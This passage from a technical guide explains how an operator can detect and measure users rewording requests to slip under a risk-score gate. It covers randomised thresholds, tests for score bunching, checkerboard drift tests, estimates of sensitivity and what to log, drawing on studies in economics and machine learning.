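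These results apply to a gate that changes how carefully people check answers. They don't cover users rewording their requests, because they rely on the assumption that the predictor does not affect the features of a case. When users reword requests to get just under the threshold, they also make the requests on either side of it different, which undermines a comparison between the two groups. Blocked requests also usually have no outcome to compare.

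### Giving different users different thresholds

An operator can measure rewording by randomly assigning each user to one of two thresholds and keeping them there for months. Outside changes affect both groups, so they don't explain a difference between them.

However, the difference in failure rates may not show whether users reworded their requests. In the running example, thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 give failure rates of 5% and 10% if nobody rewords, and 10% and 15% if everyone can reword a request to lower its score by up to 0.1 without lowering its risk. The gap is 5 percentage points in both cases because a looser threshold lets in riskier requests whether or not users reword them.

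*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a design that solves this problem. The study examined how Google users learn to notice or ignore search ads. One group saw a changed version of the ads every day. A second group saw the same changed version, but Google drew a new set of members each day from people who normally saw the old one. Both groups saw the same ads on a given day, so any difference between them came from what they had experienced before.

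For a gate, one group would face a threshold of 0.10 for months, while a fresh group would move from 0.20 to 0.10 for one day. If everyone games the gate but takes more than a day to adjust, the system acts on 20% of the long-term group's requests and fails on 10% of those. In the one-day group, it acts on 10% and fails on 5% of those. Learning therefore accounts for 10 points of coverage and 5 points of the failure rate. The design misses any rewording within the day, since both groups can do that.

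An operator can also return both groups to the same threshold at the end of the experiment and compare them then. Hohnhold and colleagues found this reliable, but it gives no results before that point, and their treatments typically lasted about three months. They also found it practically impossible to correct a simple long-running comparison for seasonal and system changes by modelling alone.

Randomising the threshold for each request would be easier but would hide much of the response. Suppose each request has an equal chance of facing 0.10 or 0.20, and users know this. Rewording to reach 0.20 then gains only a 50% chance of passing, so users will lower a score by at most 0.05 instead of 0.1. The failure rates are 7.5% and 12.5%, which reflect only half the response that either threshold would produce if it always applied. Users also apply what they learned from one threshold to the other.

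The same thing can happen by accident when one person has several accounts or devices. Coey and Bailey, researchers at Facebook, show that randomising browser cookies instead of people leaves some users partly treated. The estimate is then a weighted average of the effects of treating more of a user's cookies, which can differ from the effect of treating all of them.

Users who share wordings also make the groups less distinct. If a company writes one template for all its staff, the operator should assign the whole company to the same threshold. This makes the estimates less precise, because requests from one company resemble each other. With 100 acted-on requests per company and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, 2,000 requests carry about as much information as 336 independent ones.

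The operator should also count everyone assigned to each group, including those who stop using the system. If a strict threshold drives away people with difficult requests, comparing only the remaining users could make them appear to have improved.

A permanent holdout group can show the combined effect of many changes over a longer period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes one that Facebook shielded from its experiments. An operator could keep a small group on the original gate while adjusting the gate for everyone else. If the extra failures are tolerable, it could also leave a group with no gate, which would show the gate's full effect.

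### Looking for scores bunched at the threshold

Rewording can also change the distribution of scores. In the running example, about 100 requests normally fall in each 0.01 of the score range, or 10,000 per unit of score. If users can lower their scores by up to 0.1 to meet a threshold of 0.20, the roughly 1,000 requests that would have scored between 0.20 and 0.30 pile up at 0.20, leaving that range empty. Dividing those 1,000 requests by the normal density of 10,000 gives 0.1, the most that users can lower their scores.

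The empty range helps to interpret the bunch. A bunch of 500 could mean that all users have a reach of 0.05 or that half of them have a reach of 0.1. In the first case, the range from 0.20 to 0.25 would be empty, while in the second, the range from 0.20 to 0.30 would be half full.

Economists developed this kind of test to study taxes. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) explains that a bunch is strong evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. Measuring the response is harder because nobody observes what people would have chosen without the threshold. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) shows that at a "kink", where a tax rate changes, different responses combined with different underlying distributions can produce identical data.

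A gate's threshold is a "notch", where the payoff jumps. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) reports that one can identify the strength of the response from a notch but not from a kink. Real scores will be messier than the paper's model because some users will not respond and others will misjudge the threshold. An operator can compare the scores with those recorded before it began enforcing the gate, the kind of reference distribution the 2022 paper suggests.

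Scores can bunch at the threshold for reasons unrelated to the gate. If the score is a language model's stated confidence, it may often be a round number such as 0.2. The new customer's template in the opening example would also produce a bunch. An operator can check by moving the threshold for a random group of users. If the threshold moves from 0.20 to 0.17 and the group's bunch moves with it, those users are responding to the threshold. A bunch caused by rounding or a fixed template would stay at 0.20.

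In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied a similar response in almost a quarter of a million loan applications. They found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated the bank's ratings, even though the ratings used only hard information. The officers used multiple trials to get loans past the cut-off, including when the cut-off changed. Loans that took more trials were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were gaming the rating rather than correcting mistakes in it. Chance passes could also contribute to this pattern, because bad cases need more trials to pass.

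For a gate, the failure rate in the bunch helps distinguish gaming (25% in the running example) from improvement (20%). The operator should also check requests scored well below the threshold. If those scored 0.10 now fail 12.5% of the time, the predictor's scores may have become too low across the whole range, not just near the threshold.

Estimating how many users are gaming takes much more data than detecting that some are. Suppose 22.5% of the 1,000 requests in the bunch fail, which would mean that half of the requests were gamed. The margin of error on that failure rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true share of gamed requests could be almost anything from none to all. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points would take about 27,000 requests.

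The test also misses users who leave, and it can miss those who overshoot the threshold because they don't know where it is. A lack of bunching near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that nobody is responding.

### Testing whether the cases follow the predictions

A third kind of test replaces the model's predictions with a planned pattern and checks whether later cases follow it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It divides a feature's values into bands, predicts one class for alternate bands and the other class for the rest, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. It then tests whether a class's share of the cases changes differently when that class is predicted than when it isn't. A difference suggests that the predictions caused the shift,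 because an outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the operator swaps the pattern.

Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated streams of 100,000 cases in which predictions made similar cases more or less common. The test raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without such feedback, although they had set its significance level at 1%. In one set of 50 runs per setting, where predictions made similar cases rarer, the test detected the weakest feedback in 4% of runs, feedback ten times as strong in 50% and feedback a hundred times as strong in 100%. The false alarm rate in that set was 10%, so the test could not distinguish the weakest feedback from no feedback.

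The test worked less well alongside a live model. In one experiment, it detected the feedback in every run when it controlled all the predictions, in 58% of runs when a live model made a quarter of them, and in 4% when the live model made half. The live model soon pushed the stream into a stable state, leaving little further change to detect. The test could therefore miss the feedback from a gate that has been running for a year because its users have already finished adapting.

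Sudden outside changes caused few problems unless they happened more often than the swaps, but a gradual trend that moved cases from one band to another could mislead the test. The test also detected nothing in a credit card dataset where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, so it may also miss shifts caused by gates whose failures are rare. ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, was better at detecting drift that a live model caused, but it could not identify the cause. Another, DDM, signals drift when errors rise, and it missed the drift entirely because feedback can make predictions more accurate.

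Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test a different effect, which is whether a prediction changes the outcome of the case it concerns. They assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the failure rates under the two predictions are p and q, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at a 5% significance level, is

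N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²].

N is about 98 for detecting a difference between 10% and 20%, and about 7,200 for one between 10% and 11%. At these sizes, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, because the expected result just reaches significance. An 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated each item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant but tiny effect in the men's data and none in the women's. The test detected the effect in 5% of random samples of 1,000 records from the men's data, 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, it gave a positive result at most 4.2%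 of the time.

The test compares overall averages, so it can miss a prediction that helps some cases and harms others equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl also did not account for delayed or misrecorded outcomes. Both this test and the checkerboard require deliberately arbitrary predictions, so a gate would have to let through some requests that it would normally block.

### From two thresholds to an estimate of sensitivity

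Randomised thresholds also let an operator estimate sensitivity, which is how far the cases move per unit of change in the gate. The operator divides the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions, including the scores of blocked requests, by the distance between their thresholds. Comparing only the average scores would not work, because if everyone games the gate with a reach of 0.1, the average is the same at both thresholds even though the scores bunch in different places.

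In that example, the true sensitivity is 0.2. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 give an estimate of 0.10, and thresholds of 0.20 and 0.21 give 0.19. In general, if the reach is r and the thresholds are h apart, with h no more than r, the estimate is 2r − h, which is h below the true value of 2r.

Setting the thresholds close together magnifies noise, because the difference between the groups is divided by a small spacing. With 10,000 requests per group, two samples from the same source will differ by about 0.0044 on average. That difference alone would look like a sensitivity of 0.44 at a spacing of 0.01, which is more than twice the true value, but only 0.044 at a spacing of 0.1.

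*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for a method that deploys slightly altered versions of a model. The method needs one altered version per parameter, which is practical for a single threshold but not for a large predictor. It also assumes that the distribution changes smoothly with the model, so its guarantee does not cover a cluster of cases that moves with the threshold.

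Even a precise estimate applies only to the thresholds tried. Suppose experiments at thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 give failure rates of 10% and 15%. A straight line through them predicts 20% at 0.30. But a developer could have 1,000 requests with real risks between 0.55 and 0.65, and be able to lower each score by up to 0.35. Those requests cannot reach a threshold of 0.20, so they don't affect either measured failure rate. At 0.30 they all get through, and the failure rate is 28%.

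The Kenyan smartphone experiment is a rare test of such forecasts. Björkegren and colleagues predicted how well two decision rules, one from ordinary machine learning and one designed to resist manipulation, would work once people knew the formulas. They correctly predicted that the manipulation-resistant rule would do better, but misjudged by how much. For identifying high earners, they expected its typical error to be $0.83 lower than the ordinary rule's, but it was only $0.21 lower, though this comparison used fewer than 100 person-weeks of data per rule. Across all the characteristics they tried to predict, they expected a reduction of $0.49 and found one of $0.62.

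Sensitivity is the largest response to a change between any two gates. An experiment that tests only a few thresholds may miss that response, so it mainly gives a lower bound on sensitivity, but guarantees that account for users' responses need an upper bound.

### What to record

None of these tests works well with a log that keeps only accepted requests and their results. An operator needs the following for every attempt:

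| Record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| The request's text, time and user, with a link to earlier attempts at the same task | To find retries and compare the original request with the reworded one |
| The score used at the time and the version of the predictor | A later version may give the same request a different score |
| The threshold in force and the user's experimental group | To check whether a bunch follows the threshold |
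| The decision, including any random draw or human override | To separate the gate's effect from the effects of other choices |
| The outcome, when and how someone judged it, and any help a person gave | To compare failure rates without counting rescued cases as the system's successes |

Records of blocked attempts need the same detail, with the outcome marked as unknown unless an audit or private test supplies it. Marking unknown outcomes as failures would make the gate look more accurate than it is.

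Even a complete log won't include changes users make before they first submit a request. Someone who has learned the rule may write a request that scores 0.20 straight away, leaving no earlier version to compare it with. The operator should start recording scores before enforcing the gate, because it cannot collect that baseline once users have adapted.
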